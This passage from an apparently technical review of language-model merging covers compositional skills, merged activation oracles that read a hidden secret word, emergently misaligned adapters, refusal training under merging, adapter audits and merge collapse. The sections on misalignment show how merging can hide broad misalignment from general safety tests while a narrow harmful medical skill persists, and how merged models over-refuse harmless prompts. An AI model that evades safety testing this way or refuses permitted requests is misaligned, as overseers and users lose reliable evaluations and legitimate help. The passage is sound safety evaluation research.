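In classification, every merge did better on new pairings than joint training did, and the best merges led by 6.5 points. But those merges scored only 2.1 points above the base model, CLIP, which reached 59.4%. CLIP could already recognise a photograph of an apple, so little of that ability came from merging. Without the base model's score for comparison, the lead over joint training would look like strong evidence of recombination.

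Joint training did worse on new pairings than no training. One likely reason is that style partly predicts category in the training data. Each style appears with only four of the 24 categories, so a model trained on all the data can learn that a quick drawing must show fruit, a tree, or something to do with music or sport. That rule fails on a quick drawing of a bird. An expert trained on a single category in a single style cannot learn this rule.

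Merging has a clearer advantage in image generation, where most merges beat both the base model and joint training on new pairings. The caption scores differ by little more than a point, but the FID gap is larger: 69.2 for the plain average, 75.8 for joint training and 93.9 for the base model (lower is better).

In language, by contrast, most merges did worse than the base model on new pairings, as did joint training. Fisher merging was the clear exception, but it had barely learned the trained tasks, scoring 26.7 against the base model's 25.5. The result for TIES is uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. One gives the 17.5 above, while another gives 20.0 to 26.1 depending on the coefficient, which would put TIES ahead of the base model at every setting.

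The low scores also suggest a more basic failure than a missing skill. Three of the five tasks have only two or three possible answers, so a model that picked a valid answer at random would be right between a third and a half of the time on them. Averages of 16 to 18 probably mean that the models often gave no valid answer, perhaps because they replied in the wrong language or answered a different task.

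Methods that scored better on pairings the parent models were trained on tended to score better on new pairings in classification, but worse on new pairings in language. RegMean and MaTS showed this most strongly. They kept the most of what the parents had learned, and did best on new pictures but worst on new combinations of task and language. Tam and colleagues suggest that generalising across languages is harder, since a model trained on English would not be expected to write Arabic. Another possible reason is that a merged model that can still summarise in Thai will keep writing Thai when it should write Korean.

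The ranking depends partly on which settings Tam and colleagues tried. Task arithmetic with a coefficient of 1/24, or about 0.04, on each of 24 task vectors is the same as plain averaging. They tried coefficients only from 0.1 upwards, so task arithmetic did worse than plain averaging when a lower coefficient would have matched it. At 0.5, its accuracy on old pairings fell to 2.5%. MaTS and RegMean both gained 0.8 points over plain averaging on new pictures, but MaTS needed about 100,000 times as much computation as averaging, and RegMean about 800 times as much.

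Tam and colleagues also varied the number of parent models. In classification, going from two to 23 lowered the plain average's accuracy on old pairings from 68.9% to 63.1% but raised it on new pairings from 57.2% to 60.6%, with little change after about ten parents. They explain that adding parents increases interference but also brings a wider range of abilities.

A merge of two parents scored below the base model's 59.4% on new pairings, and the average needed six parents to beat it. Some of the improvement from adding parents may therefore be recovery of abilities that fine-tuning had damaged. An average of 23 parents includes only a small fraction of each one's changes, so it keeps more of what CLIP could do before fine-tuning. In language, going from two parents to four lowered the plain average's score on old pairings from 49.8 to 42.5 and barely changed its score on new pairings,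 from 17.1 to 17.3.

### Solving maths problems by writing code

Tam and colleagues' base model could already do much of what they tested. Prabhakar and colleagues chose a task that was hard for their base model, Llama-7B. The task, GSM-Hard, consists of school maths problems with awkwardly large numbers, such as one about pies cut into 425,558 pieces. A model can avoid the arithmetic by writing a short program for a computer to run, but this requires it to both reason about the problem and write code.

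Researchers trained one LoRA adapter on maths problems and another on general coding, then added the two weight changes, scaling them by a separate pair of coefficients in each layer. They set the coefficients with a short run of gradient training, using a small sample of the adapters' training data and no GSM-Hard problems. The adapters stayed fixed, but training the coefficients goes slightly beyond merging in the strict sense.

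The base model solved 5.9% of the problems, the coding parent 8.0%, the maths parent 14.2% and the merge 21.1%. The base model and the maths parent were first given eight worked examples of answers written as programs, so they had a reasonable chance of using the right format.

Prabhakar and colleagues argue from these numbers that the merge must have solved problems that neither parent could. The base model solved 5.9% of the 1,319 test problems, the maths parent solved 8.3 percentage points more than that, and the coding parent 2.1 points more. If each parent could still solve every problem the base model could, the two parents together solved at most 5.9 + 8.3 + 2.1 = 16.3% of the test. The merge solved 21.1%, so at least 4.8% of the problems, or about 63, were ones that neither parent solved.

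The argument depends on that "if", which may not hold, because fine-tuning often makes a model fail some problems it used to solve while it learns to solve others. If the two parents solved entirely different problems, they could have covered 14.2 + 8.0 = 22.2% of the test between them, which is more than the merge solved. Counting the problems that the merge solved and both parents failed would settle this. Each model also gave essentially one answer per problem, so the parents might have solved some of the 63 with more attempts.

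Training one adapter on both datasets gave 18.8%. The merge scored 2.3 points higher, a lead small enough to be chance. Some of the lead comes from format, because the jointly trained model did not always write a program, even after eight examples, while merged models did so more than 99% of the time. Two standard merging methods, TIES and DARE, did worse than joint training.

The same kind of merge also did better than training one model on all the data, both at answering questions about a *Dungeons & Dragons* manual and at reading biomedical texts. The textbooks and the question-and-answer examples needed different training procedures, which made them awkward to mix, so Prabhakar and colleagues trained the model on the books first and the examples afterwards. Training in that order can overwrite what the model learned from the books, which makes it an easier baseline to beat than mixed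 training. On the game manual, models that could look up passages still did better than the merge.

### Two skills and three skills

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested combinations under tighter control in *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*. They taught a model small tasks, each with no more than 500 examples that spelled out the reasoning. One task was to find the next letter of the alphabet, another was to join letters, and a third was to multiply using the number that computers assign to a letter (97 for "a"). The test problems required two or three of these skills in sequence, and no training example combined them.

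A model trained in the ordinary way tends to carry out one skill and stop. Yin and colleagues therefore put random letters, marked as an earlier stage of reasoning, between the question and the worked solution in some training examples, so that the model learns to carry out its skill after other text. At test time, a program lets the model finish one stage of reasoning, adds a marker for the next stage and lets it continue. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with Qwen2.5-7B after training on ordinary examples and on these "composable" ones.

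| Skills combined | Merging, ordinary | Merging, composable | Joint training, ordinary | Joint training, composable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter + multiplication | 70.4 | 95.4 | 3.6 | 96.3 |
| Joining + next letter | 54.8 | 19.2 | 60.9 | 63.3 |
| Joining + multiplication | 77.0 | 75.4 | 72.1 | 74.3 |
| All three | 61.3 | 63.1 | 82.3 | 86.7 |

The jointly trained model's jump from 3.6% to 96.3% shows why fair conditions matter. The model had learned both skills either way, but none of its answers used both kinds of reasoning with ordinary examples, while 98.9% did with composable ones. Merging scored 70.4% on the same problems, so anyone who tested only the ordinary version could have concluded that merging created an ability that joint training failed to produce.

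When two skills are combined, merging and joint training often perform similarly, and which does better depends on the task and the format. When all three skills were combined, joint training did much better, scoring 86.7% against 63.1% for merging. It also did much better in a writing test that required the model to use a literary device, a rhetorical device and a logical one in a single sentence. With composable examples, joint training earned full marks 33.1% of the time, compared with 19.2% for merging.

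This seems to conflict with Prabhakar and colleagues' recommendation to merge models rather than train on mixed data, but their main results are all for two skills. When they merged three adapters, each trained on the same word-counting task with a differently formatted prompt, every merging method did worse than training on the mixed data. Both papers therefore suggest that merging does worse relative to training on mixed data as the number of skills rises, though each tested very few sets of three. More parents cause more interference and make it harder to find coefficients that suit all of them.

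The studies also combined models differently. Prabhakar and colleagues trained a pair of coefficients for every layer, while Yin and colleagues used ordinary task arithmetic. Yin and colleagues' small tasks also shared one format, so their data was easy to mix, and joint training avoided the difficulties that limited it with the textbooks. Tam and colleagues found that merging more parent models helped on new pairings, but a photograph of fruit involves only one object and one style, however many parents are merged.

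Writing out the reasoning probably makes it easier for a model to combine two skills, because it can write down the result of the first and then apply the second to it, rather than using both at once. *Position* (2025), which calls for a pause in recycling LoRA adapters, considers the harder case where a model must connect two facts without writing anything in between. Suppose one adapter has learned who Anna's employer is, and another has learned where that company has its headquarters. The paper argues that adding or linearly merging the adapters should not enable a model to say where Anna's employer is based. A larger coefficient for the second adapter might produce the right city, but only by making the model more likely to name that city in general, so it would fail once the model had to distinguish between more people and companies.

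### Merging with parents that know nothing

If a merged model's ability comes from its parents, that ability should disappear when the parents contain nothing useful. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*. They collected 958 LoRA adapters that users had published for Llama 3.1 8B and examined whether merging them could help with 62 tasks, given 100 examples of each. They used the examples to choose adapters and to set a coefficient for each weight matrix that the adapters change. For comparison, they also trained a new adapter on the same examples.

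| Model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 46.7 |
| New adapter trained on the 100 examples | 65.7 |
| Merge of public adapters | 65.2 |
| Merge of public adapters and the new adapter | 67.5 |
| Merge of random adapters and the new adapter | 67.2 |

Merging public adapters gained 18.5 points over the base model, but training a new adapter on the same 100 examples did just as well. Adding the public adapters to the new one gained another 1.8 points, and replacing all the public adapters' weights with random numbers of similar size kept 1.5 of those points. Liu and colleagues think the extra adapters mainly stop the model from fitting the 100 examples too closely. This explanation is still tentative because the usual techniques for preventing overfitting helped less, with the best reaching 65.9%.

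Liu and colleagues got consistently better results from merging adapters they had trained themselves for the other tasks in the test than from merging public ones. When they left out the most useful of these adapters, a few at a time, performance fell until it was about the same as with random numbers. Knowledge seems to pass from parents to the merged model, but only from parents trained on something close to the new task. This fits Li and colleagues' theorem about the overlap between old and new tasks.

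Random parents would be easy to add to many of the experiments described so far. For example, the pool in Model Swarms had no adapter trained on the target task, so the result of Liu and colleagues doesn't directly apply to it. Only a test could show how much the parents' knowledge contributed.

### Which problems a merge solves

Two models can have similar total scores without having learned the same things. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) merged two specialist models and tested them on AppWorld, where a model completes tasks in simulated apps. It found no significant difference between merging and joint training on the same data (p = 0.66), although every trained model beat the base model. The test was small, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the comparison doesn't show whether the models succeeded on the same tasks.

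*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) looks at individual problems. It used reinforcement learning to train five copies of a small Qwen3 model, one each in maths, coding, science, following instructions and using tools. A TIES merge of the five averaged 61.0 on nine benchmarks, practically the same as the 61.2 for a model trained on all the subjects together. On one set of competition maths problems, the merge scored 81.2%, higher than the maths specialist's 77.7%.

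The team then listed the problems that each model solved and the common starting model had not. It compared these lists with the problems that at least one of the five specialists had newly solved, using

overlap = (newly solved by both) / √(newly solved by the model × newly solved by the specialists)

If the specialists newly solved 40 problems and the merged model newly solved 30, with 24 in common, the overlap is 24/√(40 × 30), or about 0.69. Identical lists would give an overlap of 1.

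In most subjects, the merge overlapped more with the specialists than the jointly trained model did. The paper concludes that merging mainly passes on what the specialists had learned, while joint training develops more new abilities. The merge also solved some problems that no specialist had, but this is weak evidence of a new ability. Each model had only one recorded answer per problem, and the same specialists would solve a somewhat different set of problems on a second run. The overlap between two such runs would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

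If the conclusion holds, models with equal scores can have different abilities. That would fit Zhou and Rodolà's experiment, in which joint training produced a model that extracted secret words much better than any merge they tried.

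## Capabilities that merging cannot create, and those it dilutes

Training a model jointly on two skills can produce an ability that weighted merges of those skills fail to reproduce. Merging can also remove one of a parent model's behaviours much faster than another. In experiments by Zhou and Rodolà, the behaviour that faded first was the one a general safety test would be most likely to detect.

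One study compares trained and emergent capabilities in the same LoRA adapter. Trained capabilities are those the adapter's training examples required, while emergent ones appeared after training although no example required them.

### Finding a word that another model hides

An activation oracle is a language model with an adapter for answering questions about another model's internal activity. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained the ones that Zhou and Rodolà merged. To use an oracle, a program first runs the examined model on a prompt and records its activations, the lists of numbers that its layers pass on for each token. The program then gives the oracle a question that begins with placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, it adds a recorded list v to the oracle's own list h at each placeholder:

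h ← h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The double bars stand for length. Scaling v to the length of h gives activations from different layers a comparable influence.

The emergent capability is identifying the secret word in the game Taboo. Each examined model has learned to give hints about one word, such as "moon", without ever saying it, and refuses to reveal the word when asked. The oracle has to work it out from the model's activations. No oracle was trained on this task. One parent had learned to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text is positive, and the other to answer questions about hidden instructions, such as what tone the model had been told to adopt.

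On Qwen3-8B, the jointly trained oracle found the secret word 23.7% of the time, while no parent or merge exceeded 12.6%. Zhou and Rodolà tried TIES and weighted merges with a range of coefficients. The best merge, which used equal coefficients, kept 53% of the joint oracle's success with secret words and, after subtracting what guessing would achieve, 84% of its trained skill at yes-or-no questions. One parent alone matched the joint oracle on the yes-or-no questions.

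*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that oracles often invent details or answer vaguely. An oracle can also seem to read a model's thoughts when it has only reconstructed the surrounding text, but reconstructing the text wouldn't reveal the word here, because the text doesn't contain it.

A more serious concern is that scores depend on which activations the oracle receives. Karvonen and colleagues tested an oracle for Gemma-2-9B that had trained only on hidden instructions. It found 4.4% of the secret words when given the activations of a whole prompt, and 21.6% when given those of a single well-chosen token. A parent oracle can therefore look weak because its input was poorly chosen, so a fuller test would try several tokens with every oracle.

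The comparison also requires the joint oracle to have trained only on the parents' two tasks, as Zhou and Rodolà describe it. Karvonen and colleagues also trained some oracles on a third task, predicting the text before or after the recorded tokens. On Qwen3-8B, this task in particular made oracles much better at finding secret words. If the joint oracle had also trained on it, part of its lead would come from data that neither parent had seen.

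### How much of the joint oracle lies within reach

Zhou and Rodolà next measured how close a merge could come to the joint oracle's weights. Let J, C and L be the changes to the base model's weights in the joint oracle, the classification parent and the hidden-instruction parent. They looked for the coefficients α and β that minimise

‖J − αC − βL‖²

This is a least-squares projection. The projection of J is the blend αC + βL closest to J, and the remainder is J minus that blend.

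In a two-dimensional picture, the horizontal direction represents everything that blends of the two parents can reach, and the vertical direction represents everything they can't. Suppose the joint change is an arrow that goes 3 units right and 4 units up, so its length is 5. The closest reachable point is 3 units to the right, directly below the arrow's tip. The projection onto the horizontal therefore captures 9 of the arrow's 25 units of squared length, or 36%. Changing the coefficients only moves the point left or right, so no blend can get closer to the tip than 4 units.

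The real figures are similar, with the projection capturing 37% of the squared length on Qwen3-8B and 30% on Gemma-2-9B. Zhou and Rodolà then gave each module (each table of weights that the adapter changes) its own pair of coefficients. The projection still captured only 40% and 33%, although the number of coefficients rose from two to several hundred. The parents' changes were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of 0.08 and 0.04, so they were not cancelling each other out.

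The remainder seems to matter for the skill, but only together with the rest. Applied to the base model by itself, it found none of the secret words. Zhou and Rodolà then started from the projection, which scored 9.7%, and added the remainder back gradually:

change(γ) = projection + γ · remainder

At γ = 1 this is the joint oracle again, so the score had to reach 23.7% there. It rose almost linearly with γ, staying within 1.4 points of a straight line. Adding half of the remainder gave about half of the improvement, and the skill did not appear suddenly at any threshold.

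The percentages of squared length are hard to interpret without a second joint oracle for comparison. Two training runs on the same data usually end at different weights, so a second joint oracle might also lie mostly outside the reach of the first. We therefore can't tell how much of the remainder is specific to the skill rather than to one run. Closeness in weights is also a poor guide to behaviour, since the equal merge scored 12.6% and the projection, which is closer to the joint oracle, scored only 9.7%. The merges' low scores are therefore stronger evidence than the geometry of the weights.

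### How far the limit extends

Zhou and Rodolà conclude that merging cannot create a superadditive capability, but their evidence covers only weighted combinations of these two LoRA adapters. They searched thoroughly only among coefficients that apply to the whole model. With separate coefficients for each module, they tested the least-squares solution but did not search for the combination that finds the most words. Swapping whole layers at their original depth is a special case of this per-module weighting, with coefficients of 0 and 1.

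The geometric argument doesn't cover methods that treat each weight separately. TIES drops some changes and keeps others, so it can leave the span of the two parents, and the only evidence against it is its low test score. Conceptual expansion has a filter value for every weight, so it could reach almost any change, including the joint oracle's, but a small search set gives very little guidance for choosing so many values. The search would also need examples with known secret words, whereas the joint oracle learned the skill without any. Zhou and Rodolà did not test merging of fully fine-tuned models either.

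Other experiments show that the general conclusion is too broad. Yin and colleagues' merged model did almost as well as a jointly trained model at finding the next letter and then multiplying. Each parent was presumably weak at this because neither had learned both steps. The difference may be that their model could write down its first result, while an oracle has to interpret the activations and name the word without a written step.

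*Position* argued that two adapters holding one fact each won't connect them, and tested the idea. One adapter learned who was married to whom, another learned where each spouse lived, and the model was then asked where the first person's spouse lived. The facts were all false, and many of the names were invented, so that the base models would not already know the answers. With only these two adapters, accuracy stayed below 10%, whether the method averaged them or chose between them for each token. Accuracy improved only with a third adapter trained on the combined question, and even that often failed when the names were unfamiliar. Asking the model to reason step by step did not solve the problem. Yin and colleagues' parent models had been trained on worked reasoning in a shared format, which may be what makes writing out the steps effective.

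*Position* also proves a version of the result for a model with one layer. In that model, the smallest change that teaches one new fact is

ΔW = (new answer − old answer) kᵀ / ‖k‖²

where k is the pattern of activity that the question produces. When the same question comes up again, the change replaces the old answer with the new one. Suppose one adapter responds to "Anna's employer" with "Acme", and another responds to "Acme's headquarters" with "Oslo". A question about the headquarters of Anna's employer partly resembles both patterns, so the merged model outputs a mixture of "Acme" and "Oslo". It never passes "Acme" from the first adapter to the second. A deeper model could in principle do this, with an early layer finding the company and a later one finding the city, so the proof doesn't settle the matter for real language models. The experiments suggest that it rarely happens.

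### Behaviour that both parents share

The other two findings concern capabilities that at least one parent already has. Zhou and Rodolà took two adapters from other researchers' work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad advice makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. One adapter was trained to give bad medical advice and the other risky financial advice. With either adapter, the model also gave misaligned answers to general questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Here the bad advice is the trained capability and the broad misalignment is the emergent one.

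They merged each adapter A with a second adapter B by weighted average, where λ here is B's share. When B was benign, they first scaled it to match A's size in every module. The table shows the percentage of broad misalignment that survived as λ grew, where 100% means the weighted average of A's and B's rates if B was misaligned, or the bad-medical adapter's original rate if B was benign.

| Base model and partner | λ = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
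|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | 89 | 91 | 83 | 96 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, benign partner | 78 | 62 | 37 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | 92 | 86 | 88 | 83 | 92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, benign partner | 77 | 45 | 19 | 5 | 1 |

When both parents were broadly misaligned, between 83% and 96% of the misalignment survived at every setting, although the parents had learned it from different kinds of advice. When the bad-medical adapter was merged with a benign partner, the misalignment fell much faster than that adapter's share of the merge. At λ = 0.4, the merge still contained 60% of the adapter's change, but only 10% of the misalignment remained on Qwen and 5% on Llama.

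### Why a merged model can look safer than it is

The narrow harmful skill faded more slowly than the broad misalignment. In the Qwen merge with λ = 0.4, the model kept 37% of its tendency to give harmful medical answers and 10% of its broad misalignment. Across 28 combinations of adapter and λ, Zhou and Rodolà found that the broad misalignment had fallen significantly further in 22 and the narrow skill in none. Two other benign partners, one trained on mathematics and one on retrieval, gave the same pattern.

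In a hypothetical example, a model gives misaligned answers to 20% of general questions and 60% of medical ones. After such a merge, the rates would be 2% and about 22%. Someone who tested the merged model with 50 general questions would have a 36% chance of seeing no misaligned answers. They might then think the model was repaired, though it would still give harmful answers to more than one in five medical questions. Before the merge, the same test would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

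The narrow skill seems to survive longer because the adapter stores it more redundantly. Zhou and Rodolà kept random subsets of an adapter's changes and set the rest to zero, without merging it with anything. The narrow skill survived better than the broad misalignment in all 30 comparisons. Which changes they kept also mattered a great deal. On Qwen, keeping the largest quarter preserved 86% of the narrow skill and 74% of the broad misalignment, while keeping a random quarter preserved neither. A simpler explanation may also fit, that the adapter pushes the model less strongly towards misbehaviour on unfamiliar questions, so any weakening returns it to normal there first.

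The merging method affected how quickly the behaviours were lost. Plain weighted merging and DARE preserved the most, and TIES and DARE-TIES the least. With only 10% of the benign adapter on Qwen, plain merging kept 85% of both behaviours, while TIES, which is meant to protect the parents' skills from interference, kept 48% of the broad misalignment and 66% of the narrow skill.

Merging can also remove the narrow and the broad misalignment together. When the adapters were not scaled to equal size, a 10% share of the retrieval adapter was enough to eliminate both. That adapter was strongly aligned, so the order in which behaviours fade depends partly on how strong the adapter being merged in is.

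Each behaviour was measured with only eight questions, each asked many times, so the reported intervals reflect variation between answers but not the choice of questions. A language model judged the answers, and one person who checked 62 of them agreed with its judgements 90% of the time.

### What happens to refusals

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and merging can weaken that training, leave it intact or let it crowd out other skills. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) give an example of crowding out in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*. Using full fine-tuning instead of adapters, they trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts from 0 to 3 and another to refuse harmful prompts, including disguised ones, then merged the two with equal coefficients.

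| Model | Harm graded correctly | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading parent | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusing parent | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The merged models kept nearly all the refusals but lost most or all of the grading. They also refused about a fifth to a quarter of harmless prompts. Someone who tested only refusals would conclude that the merge had preserved the parents' safety training.

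The two task vectors were almost exactly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so they did not directly oppose each other. But the refusing parent had trained on about 29 times as many examples, and its changes were four to five times as large in every layer. A plain average halves both parents' changes, so the grading parent's remain much smaller. TIES strengthens the imbalance because it keeps the largest changes and, where signs conflict, uses the sign with the larger total. This was the refusing parent's sign in 73.5% of conflicts.

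Choudhary and colleagues also trained a refusing parent on only as many examples as the grading parent. With three of the four methods, the merged models still graded no more than 10.5% of prompts correctly. The fourth, DARE-TIES, produced a model that graded 20.0% correctly but refused only 29.2% of harmful prompts. The difference in the amount of training data therefore can't be the whole explanation.

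The merged models' poor grading may be partly a problem of answer format. A model that picked one of the four grades at random would be right about a quarter of the time if the grades were equally common. The merged models scored below 1%, which suggests that they hardly ever gave a valid grade, perhaps because they refused the prompt instead. Showing them a few examples of the required answer would help to tell whether they had lost the ability to judge harm or were only failing to report their judgment as a grade.

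Blending in a model without safety training has the opposite effect. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merges of instruction-tuned models with their own base models. As the base model's share grew, safety scores on a test of toxic text fell to about the base model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that any such merge is at least as safe as the base model, which is already public. These results are consistent with that claim but don't guarantee it, because a merged model can behave in ways outside the range of its parents.

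*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports experiments that copied blocks of weights from safety-trained models into counterparts without that training. Copying more blocks sometimes made the model refuse fewer harmful prompts. The share of a merged model's weights that comes from a safety-trained parent is therefore an unreliable guide to how safely the merged model behaves.

Merging can also restore refusals that a model lost during fine-tuning. *SafeMERGE* (2025) describes a method that merges selected layers of the fine-tuned model with those of a safety-trained model, restoring many of the refusals while largely preserving the skill learned in fine-tuning. This is retention in the sense used earlier, since one parent already refuses harmful requests.

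### Whether auditing the parents is enough

Many public adapters fail basic checks. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) examined a random sample of 80, checking whether each was trained on exactly the base model its owner listed and whether it changed that model by more than a negligible amount. Only 7.5% passed. One adapter offered for Llama 3.1 had been trained on Llama 3, which has the same architecture, so it loads without an error but adds changes meant for different weights. Another changed its base model so little that it had practically no effect.

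Such defects can distort research on merging. Simply adding up a set of adapters that included the mismatched one lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 21.7 points, while adding up the set that passed the checks lowered it by 9.2 points. Halving the changes in the checked set removed nearly all of its loss. The earlier study of nearly a thousand public adapters found that they helped barely more than random numbers did, but Aharon and colleagues point out that it did not check for mismatched base models. Some of those adapters may have been useless because they were made for different weights.

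These checks are only a first step, since an adapter can pass both and still be harmful. Testing each parent's behaviour is more informative, but Zhou and Rodolà's results show why it can't reliably predict how the merged model will behave. A behaviour found in one parent may persist, weaken or disappear, depending on the other parents. Testing the parents separately also can't reveal an ability that appears only when they are combined, so parents that each look harmless could still produce a harmful model.

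The merged model therefore needs its own tests. Song and Zheng recommend checking its overall safety scores and whether its safety is consistent across levels of capability. In *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026), merging in a harmless mathematics skill left refusals of a fixed list of harmful prompts intact on two base models with strong safety training, but reduced them on a third with weaker training. Such a list is a weak test, because passing it did not predict how well a merged model would resist deliberate attempts to get around its refusals. Some models that looked equally safe on the list differed greatly under these attempts.

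Ma and colleagues also tried to screen parents by their weights alone, before merging. The screen detected one kind of parent that weakens refusals but missed others, including an ordinary instruction-tuned parent that weakened them slightly. Often the weakness was already in the base model, so an audit limited to the adapters would not have found it.

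## Merging collapse and attempts to predict it

Merging collapse is a severe drop in performance on some task after merging models that each did well alone. It is common when eight models are merged, and it can happen with two. Several recent studies try to predict it without testing the merged model. So far, the most useful predictors are the size of the original models' weight changes and the effect of one model's changes on another's outputs. Conflicts in the signs and directions of those changes, which TIES tries to fix, predict collapse poorly.

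### How often merges collapse

In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight base models on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of English language tests. The base models came from the Llama, Qwen and T5 families, and the largest had 14 billion weights. For each base model, they merged all eight parents at once with each of five methods. The table gives the percentage accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B on four of the tasks.

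| Model | SST-2 | QNLI | QQP | WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent trained on the task | 96.0 | 95.3 | 88.0 | 78.9 |
| Plain average | 94.5 | 88.3 | 63.2 | 19.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 94.4 | 88.1 | 63.2 | 22.5 |
| SLERP | 94.4 | 88.4 | 63.2 | 21.1 |
| TIES | 94.4 | 64.4 | 63.2 | 16.9 |
| DARE | 0.0 | 50.5 | 63.2 | 43.7 |

SST-2 tests whether a model can identify if a sentence from a film review is positive. Four of the five merges did this almost as well as the parent. Every merge failed on WNLI, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to.

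All four tasks have two possible answers, so the scores can indicate how the merges failed. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, all five methods scored exactly 63.2%, as would happen if each merged model gave the same answer every time. Guessing would get about half of WNLI right, so merges that scored around 20% must have favoured the wrong answer or often given no valid answer. DARE's zero on SST-2 almost certainly means the model gave no valid answers. Some of these collapses may be failures to answer in the right form, as with the medical grading in the previous section.

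Cao and colleagues also drew 25 random groups of eight from a public collection of LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B. In about two-thirds of the groups, the worst task lost more than 30% of its parent's score. Only one group stayed within 10% of the parent's score on every task.

They conclude that collapse depends on the tasks and hardly at all on the merging method. In their statistical tests, the differences between tasks were highly significant (p = 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on GLUE), while those between methods were not significant (p = 0.58). But they tested each factor separately, so when they compared methods, the large variation between tasks counted as noise and could have hidden a real difference. The method clearly mattered in some cases. TIES lost 24 points more than plain averaging on QNLI, and on Llama 3.1 8B the average loss was 22% with plain averaging and 66% with DARE. A safer conclusion is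 that some tasks collapse with any of these methods, and that a bad choice of method can ruin others.

### Hidden states and conflicting weights

To look for the cause, Cao and colleagues merged their Qwen2.5-3B parents in all 28 possible pairs. They compared the losses with four measures of conflict between the parents' task vectors, including cosine similarity and the share of weights that the two parents had changed in opposite directions. None correlated significantly with the loss under any method.

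They then ran the parents on 40 inputs, five from each task, and measured the distance between their hidden states, the lists of numbers in the last layer. This distance did correlate significantly with the loss for every method except DARE.

The paper gives p-values but not the strength of the correlations. With 28 pairs, its p-values of 0.001 to 0.006 correspond to correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6, so the distance accounts for a quarter to a third of the variation in loss. The strongest of the weight measures had a p-value of 0.085, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33. The hidden states probably predicted the loss better, but 28 pairs are too few to establish that with much confidence.

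For merges of eight models, Cao and colleagues turned the distances into similarities between 0 and 1, averaged each task's similarity to the other seven, and took one divided by the average as a difficulty score. WNLI had an average similarity of about 0.20 and a difficulty of 4.89, while the next highest task scored 2.51. The score is good at finding a single outlier like this but less good at ranking the other tasks. In one group of adapters, a task that lost 76% under plain averaging scored 8.15, but tasks that lost 40% and 30% scored only 1.94 and 1.62, below the 2.22 of a task that slightly improved.

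In a practical test, replacing the most difficult task in another group reduced the worst loss from 71% to 18% or 19%, depending on the replacement. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the other tasks had lost at most about 16% before the change.

The distance between hidden states may partly measure how much fine-tuning had to change the model. In a plain average of eight parents, each contributes only an eighth of its change. Averaging would therefore preserve a task that the base model could nearly do already but lose one that needed a large change, even if no parent interfered with another. Cao and colleagues compare the merged models with their parents but not with the base models, so their results can't distinguish this dilution from interference.

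### A bound on hidden states

Cao and colleagues also offer a theorem. Let Δ² be the average squared distance between the hidden states of the two parents that are furthest apart, and let d be the length of those lists of numbers. The distortion of a merged model is its average squared distance from the parent it resembles least. They state in their introduction that no weighted average of the parents can have a distortion below

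Δ² · d / (2(d + 1))

A simple case shows that this formula can't be right. If two parents' hidden states are 2 apart, then Δ² = 4. The midpoint is 1 away from each, which gives a distortion of 1, or Δ²/4. With d = 4,096, the formula gives a minimum distortion of almost exactly 2, twice that of the midpoint.

The expression comes from Jung's theorem, a 1901 result about the smallest ball that can enclose a set of points. If no two points are more than Δ apart, some ball with a squared radius of Δ²·d/(2(d + 1)) contains them all. The expression is an upper limit on how bad the best merge can be, and the formal theorem and proof in the same paper use it as one. The worst case occurs when there are d + 1 parents, all equally far apart. With fewer parents the limit is lower, at Δ²/4 for two, Δ²/3 for three and 7Δ²/16 for eight.

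The true general minimum is Δ²/4, because when two points are Δ apart, every point is at least Δ/2 from one of them. The theorem's claim that a merge can always achieve this minimum is also wrong, because a merge of three equally distant parents can't get below Δ²/3.

Even the correct minimum is of little use for understanding merging in particular, because it applies to any single model, including one trained jointly on all the tasks. It also averages over inputs from every task, although a merged model only has to resemble each parent on that parent's own inputs. A model could match every parent on those inputs, with no loss on any task, and still have a large distortion.

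The theorem's assumptions are also a problem. It assumes linear mode connectivity, meaning here that every weighted average of the parents has an equally low training loss. If that held for each task, merging would not cause collapse. The proof also requires the hidden states to change in proportion to the weights, so that averaging the weights averages the hidden states. Equal loss doesn't guarantee this. In the earlier example with two parents that output 6x and 4x, a blend of their weights gave 6.25x, which no average of the outputs can give. The theorem therefore adds little to the evidence for hidden states as a warning sign, which rests on the measured correlations.

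### Predicting collapse from the size of the changes

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, predict collapse from the weights alone. They first shrink the longer task vectors to the length of the shortest. At each weight, they then calculate the variance of the parents' changes, which they call interference. If one parent changes a weight by +0.20 and another by −0.10, the average change is 0.05 and the variance is 0.0225. The warning score for a merge of K parents is

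score = c √(Ī / K)

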